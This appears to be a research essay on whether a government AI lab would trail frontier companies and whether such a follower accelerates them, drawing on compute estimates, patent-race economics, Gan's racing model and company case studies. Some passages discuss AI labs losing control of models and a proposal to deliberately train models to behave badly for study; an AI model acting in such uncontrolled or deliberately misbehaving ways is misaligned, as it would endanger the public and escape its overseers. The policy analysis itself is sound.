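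6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

By the method used for the table, Alps could do about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The developers of Apertus therefore used less than a fifth of the amount estimated from the number of chips. If a state lab got the same fraction of JUPITER, its largest run would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, smaller than GPT-4's, and the estimated lag would grow to between 15 and 24 months. This is only one case, and the Swiss team was not trying to build the largest model it could.

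Apertus also shows that compute alone does not bring a model to the frontier. Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5, took between 6 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's figures, about as much as Apertus or slightly more, but Apertus was never near the frontier. The difference must come mostly from data, methods, post-training and whatever Moonshot copied from stronger models. The Swiss developers of Apertus used only public data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. A government lab would probably have to follow similar rules.

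The most obvious reason a lab gets less than a whole machine is that it has to share it. Lux, for example, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a group of eight GPUs. AMD, which paid part of the cost, can use about half of them. The other half goes to the Genesis Mission, the American government's programme to speed up science with AI, which has 297 projects in its first year. Those on Lux include designing fusion plants and forecasting river flows. A 100-day run on all of the roughly 504 nodes would take 1.2 million node-hours, about 70% of the public half. The department could give that much to a safety lab, but it would have to turn away most of the scientists it bought the machine for.

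The Argonne centre would probably come with similar obligations. Smith reports that the first phase needs at least $6 billion in private financing over 18 months, and that Argonne has invited outside organisations to reserve capacity. Investors are unlikely to leave all 100,000 chips to a lab that sells nothing.

Besides experiments, the lab would need compute to run the AI agents that write its code. Leicht thinks costs like these make the few million dollars often quoted for Chinese models very misleading. The estimated 100 days would take up 27% of a machine's year, leaving a reasonable amount of time for experiments only if the lab didn't have to share the machine with other users.

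*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the average life of AI chips at four years, after which they wear out or become obsolete. Science ministries are used to buying a large machine, running it for several years and then making the case for the next one. If a leading company's training runs grew fivefold each year, they would become 625 times larger over a four-year replacement cycle. A public lab could avoid falling behind in this way by buying chips every year, but its budget would have to rise steeply, and no single parliament can guarantee that.

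Staff may be harder to get than chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most federal employees, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. It proposes a federally funded research centre run by an outside organisation, as Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because such a centre can set its own salaries. Setting one up has recently taken about 18 months. In Europe, Petropoulos and colleagues quote auditors' findings that EuroHPC, which buys the EU's supercomputers, managed to recruit only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed a shortage of administrators and specialists.

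Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and think a well-funded public project could bring many of them home. The count is a weak guide to who would come, since it includes people who left decades ago and have careers, families and company shares in California.

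### Labs meant to lead

Some of the best-known proposals for public AI labs would have the lab match or overtake the leading companies. In the clearest example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond asks the American government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some it has reason to think are dangerous. Researchers would learn what such models can do years before companies could afford to build them. They could also deliberately train models to behave badly, which he considers too risky for a private company.

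Hammond accepts that a run of this size might produce a superintelligence by accident. He would rather find out in a government data centre disconnected from outside networks than leave it to the market. If alignment turns out to be as hard as the pessimists believe, he argues, the project would at least produce real evidence for shutting such work down. This will not reassure someone who thinks a single uncontrolled model could be fatal, because the evidence might come too late to use.

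His plan is designed to make the first assumption false. The lab's model would be the frontier even if nobody outside the data centre ever used it, though keeping it secret would make it harder for companies to copy.

Hammond's budget is out of date. He thought several billion dollars would be enough when the highest estimate for GPT-4's training cost was $200 million. If "several" means four, his lab would have spent up to twenty times as much as the leader on training. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run costs about $1.1 billion in 2026, so spending twenty times as much would now take $22 billion, and more than $130 billion by 2028.

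### Labs meant to keep level

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of what they call bridge powers, mid-sized economies that have talent and money but could not keep up with the leading companies alone. The aim is to "reach and then track or even surpass" the frontier, mostly for the sake of sovereignty, security and growth. They think existing and planned machines could together produce frontier models within a few years. They add that keeping up would probably take much more investment, and their projections show why:

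| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures cover one run and one cluster and exclude researchers' pay. A leading company may pay for several of each in a year. The figures are projected from Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 and for the cluster that trained Grok 3, assuming that the cost of a run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year and the cost of a cluster 1.9-fold. They may well be too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Dario Amodei had expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

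The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European version, a "CERN for AI" that would build large models to study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, with about €25 billion for data centres. They would spend at least a quarter of the computing and staff budget on basic research on subjects such as interpretability and reliability. The institute would not lead at first, but they want it to have the means to "one day" push forward the world's most advanced systems.

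This lab would trail the leading companies only at the start. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki wrote in 2024 that it would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units to compete with them by 2026. Each unit contains two Blackwell GPUs, so a 100-day run on all of them would use 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is towards the top of the range extrapolated above for the frontier in November 2026, so their estimate has held up quite well. At the price Petropoulos and colleagues give, the units would have cost about €16 billion. The EU's existing "AI Factories" are limited to €400 million each, enough for about 5,000 units and a run about the size of one on JUPITER.

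*CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the International Center for Future Generations, makes the institute's position depend on other developers. The institute would mostly build on open-weight models if companies kept releasing them at the frontier. But if governments restricted such releases because the models were too dangerous, it would have to develop "the next generation of closed models itself". The institute would therefore try harder to reach the frontier as AI became more dangerous, which is a concern for anyone who supports it because it would stay behind.

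Leicht's estimate is the largest. He assumes that a group of democracies, perhaps the EU, Canada and Australia, wants its own frontier lab because it can't rely on American companies for access. He estimates that the lab would cost about $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion would buy around 3 million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres for them, with 5–6 gigawatts of power. Another $65 billion would go to staff and $80 billion to keeping the support of voters and industries. He calls the numbers guesses, and some are inconsistent. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying them $5–8 million a year for four years would cost at most $4.8 billion. Even half his total, though, would be several times what the Centre for Future Generations asks for.

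Leicht expects a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after the new data centres open, and a frontier model within about two years of the launch if things go well. He sees no point in aiming lower, because a country with a second-best model is still at a disadvantage if the American government restricts the best ones, and importing is cheaper if it doesn't. This is a reasonable argument about sovereignty, but a safety lab could do much of its research on a second-best model. A government that funded one lab for both sovereignty and safety research would probably give sovereignty more weight, because ministers care more about being cut off from AI than about interpretability.

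### Labs meant to stay behind

The British government considered training a national model, nicknamed BritGPT, and decided against it. According to Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage*, a blog post by a former member of the Foundation Model Taskforce, the taskforce did not think the model would be a good use of taxpayers' money.

The same author now argues for sovereign models, with some hesitation. The post's main analogy is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, but by 1981 the bank was calling a South Korean firm the world's most efficient producer. On this view, a country that looks badly placed to build AI models today might get better at it by trying.

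The post proposes that the state lab improve on the best open-weight models rather than compete with the best closed ones, giving the country a fallback if it lost access to American AI. Compute is not the main obstacle to such a lab. In 100 days, JUPITER could perform roughly ten times the computation used to train Kimi K2.5. The steel comparison is less reassuring if the lab must remain a follower, because South Korea started far behind and overtook the leaders.

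The Federation of American Scientists proposes a lab that would evaluate existing models and sometimes train small ones, but not industry-scale ones. Its budget would be between a few tens of millions of dollars and about $130 million a year. With that budget and that task, the lab would certainly stay behind the leading companies.

### The budgets and powers that would put it in front

A lab with one AI Factory or a share of JUPITER will probably trail, unless the leading companies stop. The first assumption becomes unsafe at around €10 billion a year, if the lab spends most of it on a single site and buys quickly. The Centre for Future Generations asks for that much, which would have bought enough computing power for a training run near the estimated 2026 frontier. The lab might still have failed for lack of people or data, as Meta did for a time despite having plenty of chips. Even a successful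 lab would have needed more money almost immediately. Buying one leading cluster each year from 2026 to 2028 would cost roughly $37 billion in total, based on the cluster costs in the table above. Staying level for longer, with all the computing power needed for experiments and agents, may cost closer to Leicht's hundreds of billions.

Renting a cluster would be quicker than building one. Leicht says that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus cluster. At that rate, 100 days would cost about $4 billion, which a rich country could fund within one budget year. A government with a strong research team could therefore attempt a frontier training run if a company were willing to rent it a cluster of that size. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a way to begin, but warn that the owner could later cut the lab off.

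Legal powers could substitute for some of the money. A government could take its supercomputers away from the scientists who use them now, as Leicht suggests for the months before new data centres open. JUPITER or Lux would not be enough, but a finished Solstice might be. The American government could also adopt Hammond's scheme, compelling the leading companies to work together and allowing the largest training runs only in data centres it owns. Frontier models would then be trained in state data centres without the state outspending anyone. In the extreme version, the state would have a monopoly on frontier training, so no company would be ahead of its lab.

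The US government could keep a state lab in another country behind the frontier, because nearly all the chips in these plans come from American companies and Washington can refuse to export them. Leicht expects it to consider this if an allied project starts to succeed, and suggests that the allies threaten in return to withhold the machines and materials that American chipmakers need. A European lab with €35 billion, good researchers and a mandate to reach the frontier could still trail the leading companies if it couldn't get the chips.

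## How a follower changes the leader's speed in models of technology races

A lab that never gets enough chips to lead could still advance the frontier by making the leading companies hurry. Economists have modelled this reaction since the early 1980s, mostly as patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole reward.

### When a follower gives up

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), two firms compete for one patent, and one starts slightly earlier. Each firm pays for research continuously, and its chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. A firm racing alone would make a profit, but if both stayed in to the end, both would expect to lose money.

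In the simplest version, both firms work at the same fixed speed, so the follower can never have more experience than the leader. The follower could still win by luck, but it drops out immediately, however small the leader's head start. If both continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in pays whatever its rival does. After that, only the follower would be losing money, and it would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts, and the leader behaves as if it were alone.

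The follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, meaning that it can become the favourite rather than just win by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues allow for leapfrogging in one version of their model by splitting the research into two stages. A firm that trails in the first stage may still finish it first, and the former leader may then quit.

In another version, a follower can leapfrog the leader because each firm sees its rival's progress one period late. In every period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader continues at one step a period, as a monopolist would. Firms that are level both take two steps, at least when the finish is near enough for the prize to cover the cost. When the gap is one step, both firms randomise their choice.

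Suppose that one step costs 1, two steps cost 3 and the patent is worth 20. The leader has three steps left and the follower has four. If the leader were certain to take only one step, the follower could pay 3 to draw level, a position worth 7. To remove the follower's expected gain, the leader has to take two steps with a probability of 4/7. Its average speed in that period is about 1.6 steps, compared with 1 if the follower were one step further back. The follower quits with a probability of 8/9, so when the leader speeds up to deter it, the follower is usually about to quit.

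A distant follower has no effect on the leader in this model, while a close one has a large effect that probably won't last long. The sooner the leader sees what the follower is doing, the closer the follower must be to keep competing. Governments publish the budgets and specifications of their supercomputers, so an open state lab should worry the leading companies less than an equally good one that works in secret.

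A state lab also may not quit. The firms in the model leave because they would lose money by staying, but a parliament can keep funding a lab that will never make a profit. Fudenberg and colleagues mention that if firms could commit in advance to staying in, the firm with the head start might be the one that leaves. It is hard to imagine OpenAI or Google leaving, but the reassuring result about distant followers assumes a follower that quits if staying would lose it money.

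### How much the gap matters

A leader in these models has at most two speeds, but in *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), a doctoral thesis, firms can choose any level of effort. More effort makes a firm more likely to finish its current stage soon. Vickers solves the model for a race to complete a fixed number of stages and for a tug-of-war, which a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. The table gives each firm's effort as a percentage of what it would be if the two firms were level. The race figures are for a leader with one stage left.

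| Gap | Leader, race | Follower, race | Leader, tug-of-war | Follower, tug-of-war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One stage | 57 | 37 | 100 | 50 |
| Two stages | 25 | 10 | 50 | 13 |

In both contests, the leader makes less effort as its lead grows, and the follower's effort falls even faster. A one-stage lead at the end of the race already gives the leader about an 80% chance of winning. Vickers leaves out discounting, so a firm without a rival would have no reason to hurry. Real companies have customers waiting and investors to pay, so a long lead would presumably slow them much less.

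Other models from the period show the same pattern. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. In the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. Chance matters to these results, because when progress is certain, as in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all.

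It is unclear how long a stage lasts in AI. If a stage is one generation of AI models, and a leader trains a new generation every six months or so, a lab twelve months behind is two stages back and a lab three months behind is less than one. But the race models have only two firms, whereas the leading AI companies are already within months of each other, so each has a close rival whether or not a state lab exists. A more distant state lab would probably add little to the pressure they already feel.

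### Rivals that reduce current profits

A firm in a patent race earns nothing until the end, whereas AI companies already have sales, some of which a rival can take. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argue that a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profits before and after the innovation. When two firms are neck and neck, tougher competition reduces their current profits, so each has more to gain from getting ahead. A firm that is well behind already earns little, so tougher competition mostly lowers the profits it could expect after innovating, which discourages it from innovating.

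They tested this on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting rose with competition up to about the level of the median industry and then fell. The same inverted U appeared when they used privatisations, merger rulings and the European single market to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused. Research spending followed a similar curve, but the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant. Griffith and Van Reenen, in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace how much later work has built on the inverted U.

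The data measure profit margins, so they are only indirect evidence of how leaders respond to a follower at a given distance. Still, the theory suggests that a close follower with a competing product gives the leader a reason to pull away. A distant follower would give it less reason, since fewer customers would switch. A lab that takes no customers does not change the leader's current profits.

### Gan's model of racing AI companies

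*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI and adds the possibility of a catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies start level, and each divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the split is 45%, 50% and 5%. Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do. The speed of research grows with the square root of the compute a company gives it, and also increases as the models that help with the research improve.

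Each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Finishing earlier brings its reward forward, which is worth 0.25% a month at Gan's discount rate. It also raises the company's chance of winning a commercial prize, which represents market leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A company that finished a year ahead of two rivals who tied would have a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three finished together.

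The reason to go slowly is the risk of losing control of the AI. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company reaches each dangerous level better prepared. But a catastrophe would destroy the rewards of all three companies, so the one that caused it would bear only a third of the loss. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

To combine these incentives, Gan calculates how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the period) before a company would accept it. With N companies this hurdle is

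Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, which Gan sets at a half. For three companies, Nr is 0.75% and the contest for the prize adds 7.5%, making 8.3% after rounding. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, nobody gets ahead by speeding up and the companies count the whole hazard together. The hurdle is then just r, or 0.25%.

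The three racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If all three followed the best common rule, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%. Removing only the contest would lengthen the period to 55 months, and removing only the hazard externality would lengthen it to about 37.

### How much of this comes from the inputs

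Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chooses κ so that racing companies put 50% of their compute into research. The model can therefore be used to estimate how strong the contest must be to explain an assumed speed, but not to predict how fast companies will go.

The 69 months come out of the model, but they also move when the inputs do:

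| Case | Racing (months) | Common rule (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 18 | 69 |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed of 25%, not 75% | 18 | 48 |
| Common rule may add at most 12 months | 18 | 30 |
| Full-speed takeoff of 36 months | 36 | 84 |
| κ half as large | 29 | 69 |
| κ twice as large | 15 | 69 |

Racing is faster than the common rule in every row, as the theory predicts when delay reduces risk enough, but the gap ranges from 12 to 54 months. In the 69-month case, companies' compute keeps doubling every six months, yet they put only 0.06% of it into capability research. It is hard to see who would pay for so many chips if the models improved that slowly.

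No value of κ fits if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because discounting and the hazard externality alone then push companies past a 50% research share. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they are not strictly comparable to the 12% threshold, but someone who shares the typical researcher's view has little reason to accept Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters.

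### Whether another company makes the others faster

Gan also finds that each company puts a larger share of its compute into research when there are more companies. With two companies, the share is 11% and they take 28 months to reach the end of the takeoff period. With three, the share is 50% and they take 18 months. With four, it is 95%, the most the model allows, and they take just under 15 months. On these figures, a fourth company would end the takeoff period more than three months sooner.

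This would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to add a state lab, but the result depends on how Gan treats danger. In the main version, adding a company doesn't change the danger from the whole industry at a given research share. Each company's own models therefore account for less of that danger, and each company has less reason to hold back. It seems more natural to assume that OpenAI's models remain just as dangerous when someone else starts training models.

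Gan also calculates the hurdle under that alternative. It is still 8.3% with three companies but falls slightly, to 8.0%, with four. Each added rival reduces a company's chance of winning the prize, and beyond three companies this slightly reduces what it can gain by arriving a month earlier. A company that joins three established leaders therefore no longer makes them go faster, though it still raises the total risk because it is one more company that could cause a catastrophe.

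### A lab that starts behind

Gan's model doesn't include a lab that starts behind. All the companies begin at the same level with the same compute, and Gan lists leads and unequal resources among the model's omissions. The companies also can't change speed during the race, unlike the firms in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, where a leader can pause.

The closest case is one in which Gan makes one of the three companies do less research and calculates how the other two respond. The slow company starts level but finishes late, so in the contest for the prize it is a follower. Its lag follows from Gan's formula for the arrival date. With Gan's values, a company with a research share of x percent finishes after T months, where

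2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

Here are the results, with dates that are accurate to a few tenths of a month at best because Gan rounds the research shares:

| Slow company's research share | How long it finishes after the others (months) | Others' research share | Others finish after (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 18.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 46% | 18.5 |
| 5% | 14 | 44% | 18.7 |
| 0.06% | 49 | 35% | 20.1 |

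If a third company finishes four years late, it is hardly a competitor, and the other two take 20 months. If it finishes 10 to 14 months late, they take about a month and a half less. From the patent-race models, we would expect a follower that far behind to have almost no effect. It does affect the leaders here because κ is small. The market rewards arriving first but doesn't give the first company everything, so even a late company has some chance of the prize, and the leaders gain a little by reducing that chance.

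Whether a distant commercial follower speeds up the leaders depends partly on how readily customers switch and partly on how many leaders there are. If three companies are already level, Gan's equations imply that a fourth company a year behind barely changes what each leader gains from the contest, from 2.50% a month to 2.48%.

The same formula can be used to estimate how much a reaction would matter. Suppose a leader that puts 50% of its compute into research raises the share to 55% when it sees a new competitor. The square root of 50/55 is 0.953, so the right-hand side is 2.74, and T is 17.5 months. The leader uses a tenth more research compute and finishes half a month sooner. The gain is small partly because of the square root, and partly because a slower company would have more compute by the time it reached the later levels.

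### A lab that sells nothing

A state safety lab doesn't have to compete for market leadership. If it sells nothing and takes no customers, it doesn't change any company's chance of winning, however good its models are. The leaders then have no competitive reason to change their speed, and the half month in the example disappears. Any danger from the lab's own models lowers each company's expected gain by the same proportion at every speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't affect their choice of speed either.

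(Someone who simply counted the lab as a fourth developer in Gan's main version would get the opposite answer. Each company would then count a quarter of the danger instead of a third, and the hurdle would jump to 11%, even though the lab wanted none of the prize. This is again the assumption that each company's models become safer when another developer appears.)

A lab that sells nothing can still take customers from companies if it releases open-weight models, because some people will use them instead of paying. In Aghion and colleagues' terms, this reduces the profits of companies whose products are about as good and gives them a reason to improve. A free model that was a year old would affect the leader less, but it might strongly affect developers with weaker products.

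Government contracts could speed the companies up or slow them down. If a government chose between its own lab and a company by comparing their models, the lab would be a competitor like any other. If it reserved some work for its own lab, the effect would depend on which income the companies lost. Suppose the reserved work would otherwise have gone to the winner and amounts to a tenth of the prize. The hurdle in Gan's model then falls from 8.3% to 7.9%, and the companies slow down because there is less to win. If each company instead loses a tenth of the income it could have counted on wherever it finished, the hurdle rises to 8.6% and the companies speed up, because more depends on winning.

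The lab might also start selling later. A new government could privatise it, or ministers could ask it to cover some of its costs. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the companies know that this can happen. If two leaders see a one-in-five chance that a lab about a year behind will become a competitor, the effect is about nine days, a fifth of the month and a half in the table. With three leaders, it would be close to zero. A law barring the lab from selling access to its models would reduce the effect further if the companies expected the law to last.

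Prestige seems a weaker motive for the leader to speed up while the government lab is far behind, since a lab in fifth place doesn't take the lead from anyone. It could matter more if the lab got close, because a company that fell behind a government lab would have to explain why to its investors.

A leader might also want to stay ahead just to keep the state from catching up, for example if it expected tighter rules for private labs once the government had a comparable model. Vickers studies a similar race, in which an established firm wants a patent only to keep it from a newcomer. The established firm has an advantage, and sometimes the newcomer gives up even though it is more efficient and values the patent more. But a lab with guaranteed public money wouldn't give up, so the company would have to keep working to stay ahead.

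The lab's own success may influence the companies more than any of these motives. Gan calculates what happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive, which is roughly what a good state safety lab hopes to achieve. If the companies kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because they have less to fear, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. They finish after about 16.9 months instead of 18, according to the arrival formula.

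In this model, a lab that sells nothing and never catches up could still bring the frontier forward by a month, because its safety work leads companies to relax their caution. The lab would still be worth having, since the world ends up safer. The result assumes that the companies were holding back because of the danger, so it doesn't apply to a company that ignores the danger.

### Competition for chips, power and researchers

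A state lab also competes with the companies for inputs such as compute, which can slow them down whether or not the lab sells anything. When Gan adds a company to the model, that company brings its own compute, so the model leaves out this effect. The arrival formula can be used to estimate it, because losing compute has the same effect on research as cutting the research share by the same proportion. If the lab's purchases left a leader with 5% less compute throughout the takeoff period, and the leader's research share did not change, the leader would finish about 0.3 months later. To cancel the half month from the earlier example, the lab would have to reduce the leader's compute by about 9%.

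A single public machine would not come near that. Abecassis and colleagues cite a count that put American AI computing clusters at the equivalent of about 1.1 million JUPITER-generation chips in October 2025. If that doubled every six months, as Gan assumes compute will, it would reach about 17 million two years later. A European gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwell chips would be equivalent to about 250,000 JUPITER-generation chips, or 1.5% of that total. If those chips would all otherwise have gone to the leaders in proportion to their size, the gigafactory would delay the leaders by two or three days. A lab on the scale that Leicht has in mind, with around 3 million Blackwells, could delay them much more, especially if it bought the chips in a year when chipmakers could not increase production. Over a longer period, its orders might encourage chipmakers to build more factories, which would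 eventually help the companies too.

A company that is short of chips can also protect its research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides between research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. A company that started from Gan's split and had 5% less compute could leave its research untouched by cutting its customers' compute by a ninth. It would lose sales, but the frontier would move as fast as before. If the company cared more about this year's revenue, it would cut research compute instead, and the frontier would slow.

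Where the grid has little spare capacity, electric power should work much as chips do. A government can also decide who gets connected to the grid first, which gives a state lab more influence over a company's building plans than its budget alone would.

Gan's model doesn't include researchers, whose effect is harder to put into a formula. The few people who know how to run the largest training runs are probably harder to replace than 1% of a company's chips, and a lab that hired a dozen of them from one company might slow that company noticeably. But a safety lab is least likely to get these people, given what the companies pay. It would more easily attract safety researchers, and if they came from the leading companies, capability research there would continue at the same speed with fewer people checking whether the results were safe.

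## How leading companies have reacted to followers

AI companies have said several times, in public and in leaked memos, that a rival made them hurry. Some ways of hurrying have no effect on the frontier, though news reports usually treat these statements as evidence that the whole race is speeding up.

### Release dates, spending and capability dates

A rival can make a company release a model earlier than planned. Customers then get the model sooner, but the frontier doesn't move, because it includes unreleased models. If a rival had pushed OpenAI to release o3 in February 2025 instead of April, the public would have had a better model sooner, but OpenAI's best model would have been the same.

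A rival can also change how a company uses its money, chips and staff. The frontier advances if the company puts more of these resources into building better models, though only after some months. Moving engineers to work on a chatbot's speed or design may not improve the model's capability, and it could slow research if those engineers came from research teams.

The second assumption is about the date at which a capability first exists, which outsiders rarely see. They see releases, so a company that releases its models sooner looks like a company that builds them faster. Suppose every company cut the time between finishing a model and releasing it from four months to two. Public scores would rise unusually fast during the change and then go back to their old rate, and the frontier itself would not have moved at all. (Early releases could have an indirect effect later, because followers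 could start copying the models sooner and the companies could start earning from them sooner.)

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, most people in the field considered Google the leader in AI research, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA. Without a published score for LaMDA on the same scale as ChatGPT, it is hard to say whether OpenAI had the better model or was just the first to let the public use one.

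Google's management declared a "code red", its term for a top-priority emergency, over ChatGPT. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* relayed a New York Times report that the company was reassigning teams to AI products before its developer conference in May. A later New York Times story, which the Deccan Herald carried, described plans for more than 20 new products in 2023 and a version of the search engine with chatbot features. The Decoder reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, every Google service with over a billion users would have to include generative AI within months.

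Google first responded to ChatGPT by announcing its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard ran on LaMDA, a model Google had already built (Fortune, 2023). In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the product still had a lot of issues when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

It is much less clear that the code red made Google's models improve sooner. In May 2023, according to Fortune, Google presented a new language model, PaLM 2, and mentioned that it was developing another family called Gemini. The largest version of PaLM 2 scored 114.7 on the ECI, while GPT-4, released two months earlier, scored 126.2. The mid-sized version of the first Gemini, released in December, scored 116.9. In Epoch AI's table, the first Google model to lead the index is Gemini 2.5 Pro, released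 in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT. The code red may well have brought that date forward, because Google put many more people to work on AI. But a company with Google's researchers and chips could also have taken the lead in 28 months without an emergency.

Google's response to OpenAI is probably the best evidence that a rival can change a large company's spending. It is weaker evidence that a trailing lab could do the same, because OpenAI had the more successful product and threatened Google's search business.

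### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's position was more like a state lab's when it released R1 on 20 January 2025, because it was behind OpenAI and stayed behind. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, while OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scored 142.7. At the frontier's recent pace, that gap is about two and a half months of progress. OpenAI had also already announced o3, which scored 147.1 once Epoch AI could test it. If OpenAI's December version of o3 was about as good, R1 was about seven points, or half a year of progress, behind the best known model.

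Share prices around the world fell on 27 January, and that night Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X. Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces his post. Altman called DeepSeek's R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and promised to release some products earlier ("we will pull up some releases"). He added that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap.

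The next release was o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January. OpenAI had planned it before R1 came out, although it could easily be mistaken for a response to it. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* points out that OpenAI had said in December that the model could arrive by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finished a version and would release it in about two weeks.

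Even if R1 had brought o3-mini's release forward by a few weeks, the frontier would not have changed, because o3-mini scored 141.5, slightly less than o1. OpenAI's best model, o3, did not come out until mid-April, so any effect R1 had on release dates was too small to get o3 out within two months.

DeepSeek did seem to influence OpenAI's products. R1 showed users its reasoning as it worked, and so did o3-mini, which Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* describes as mimicking DeepSeek. In the question session Thurrott covers, Altman also said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek may have been one reason. The model scored 140.7, a little below o3-mini and nine points below GPT-5, which came out two days later, so it had no effect on the frontier.

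Altman told the same audience that OpenAI would build better models than DeepSeek but would "maintain less of a lead" than in earlier years. That lead could shrink because followers sped up, even if OpenAI's own pace didn't change.

Altman also wrote that more compute was "more important now than ever before". OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, were already leading a $100 billion effort to build data centres, so his post does not show that R1 made OpenAI spend more. R1 could even have made it spend less. A Bloomberg report in The Standard attributed the fall in share prices to doubts about whether better AI needs ever more computing power, and SoftBank's shares lost another 4.7% the next morning. A follower that makes investors doubt the need for so many chips could slow the leader by making it harder for it to raise money. A cheap and fairly good public model might cause similar doubts.

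### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. The model scored 153.1, ahead of OpenAI's best public model, GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3. OpenAI's reaction is therefore better evidence of how a company behaves after losing the lead than of how a leader treats a follower, although many accounts present it as a leader responding to a challenger.

On 1 December Altman declared a code red of his own. His memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI postponed work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). At the end of the week, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 up from later in December to the 9th (cited in Sun, 2025). OpenAI released it on the 11th, ending 23 days without the public lead.

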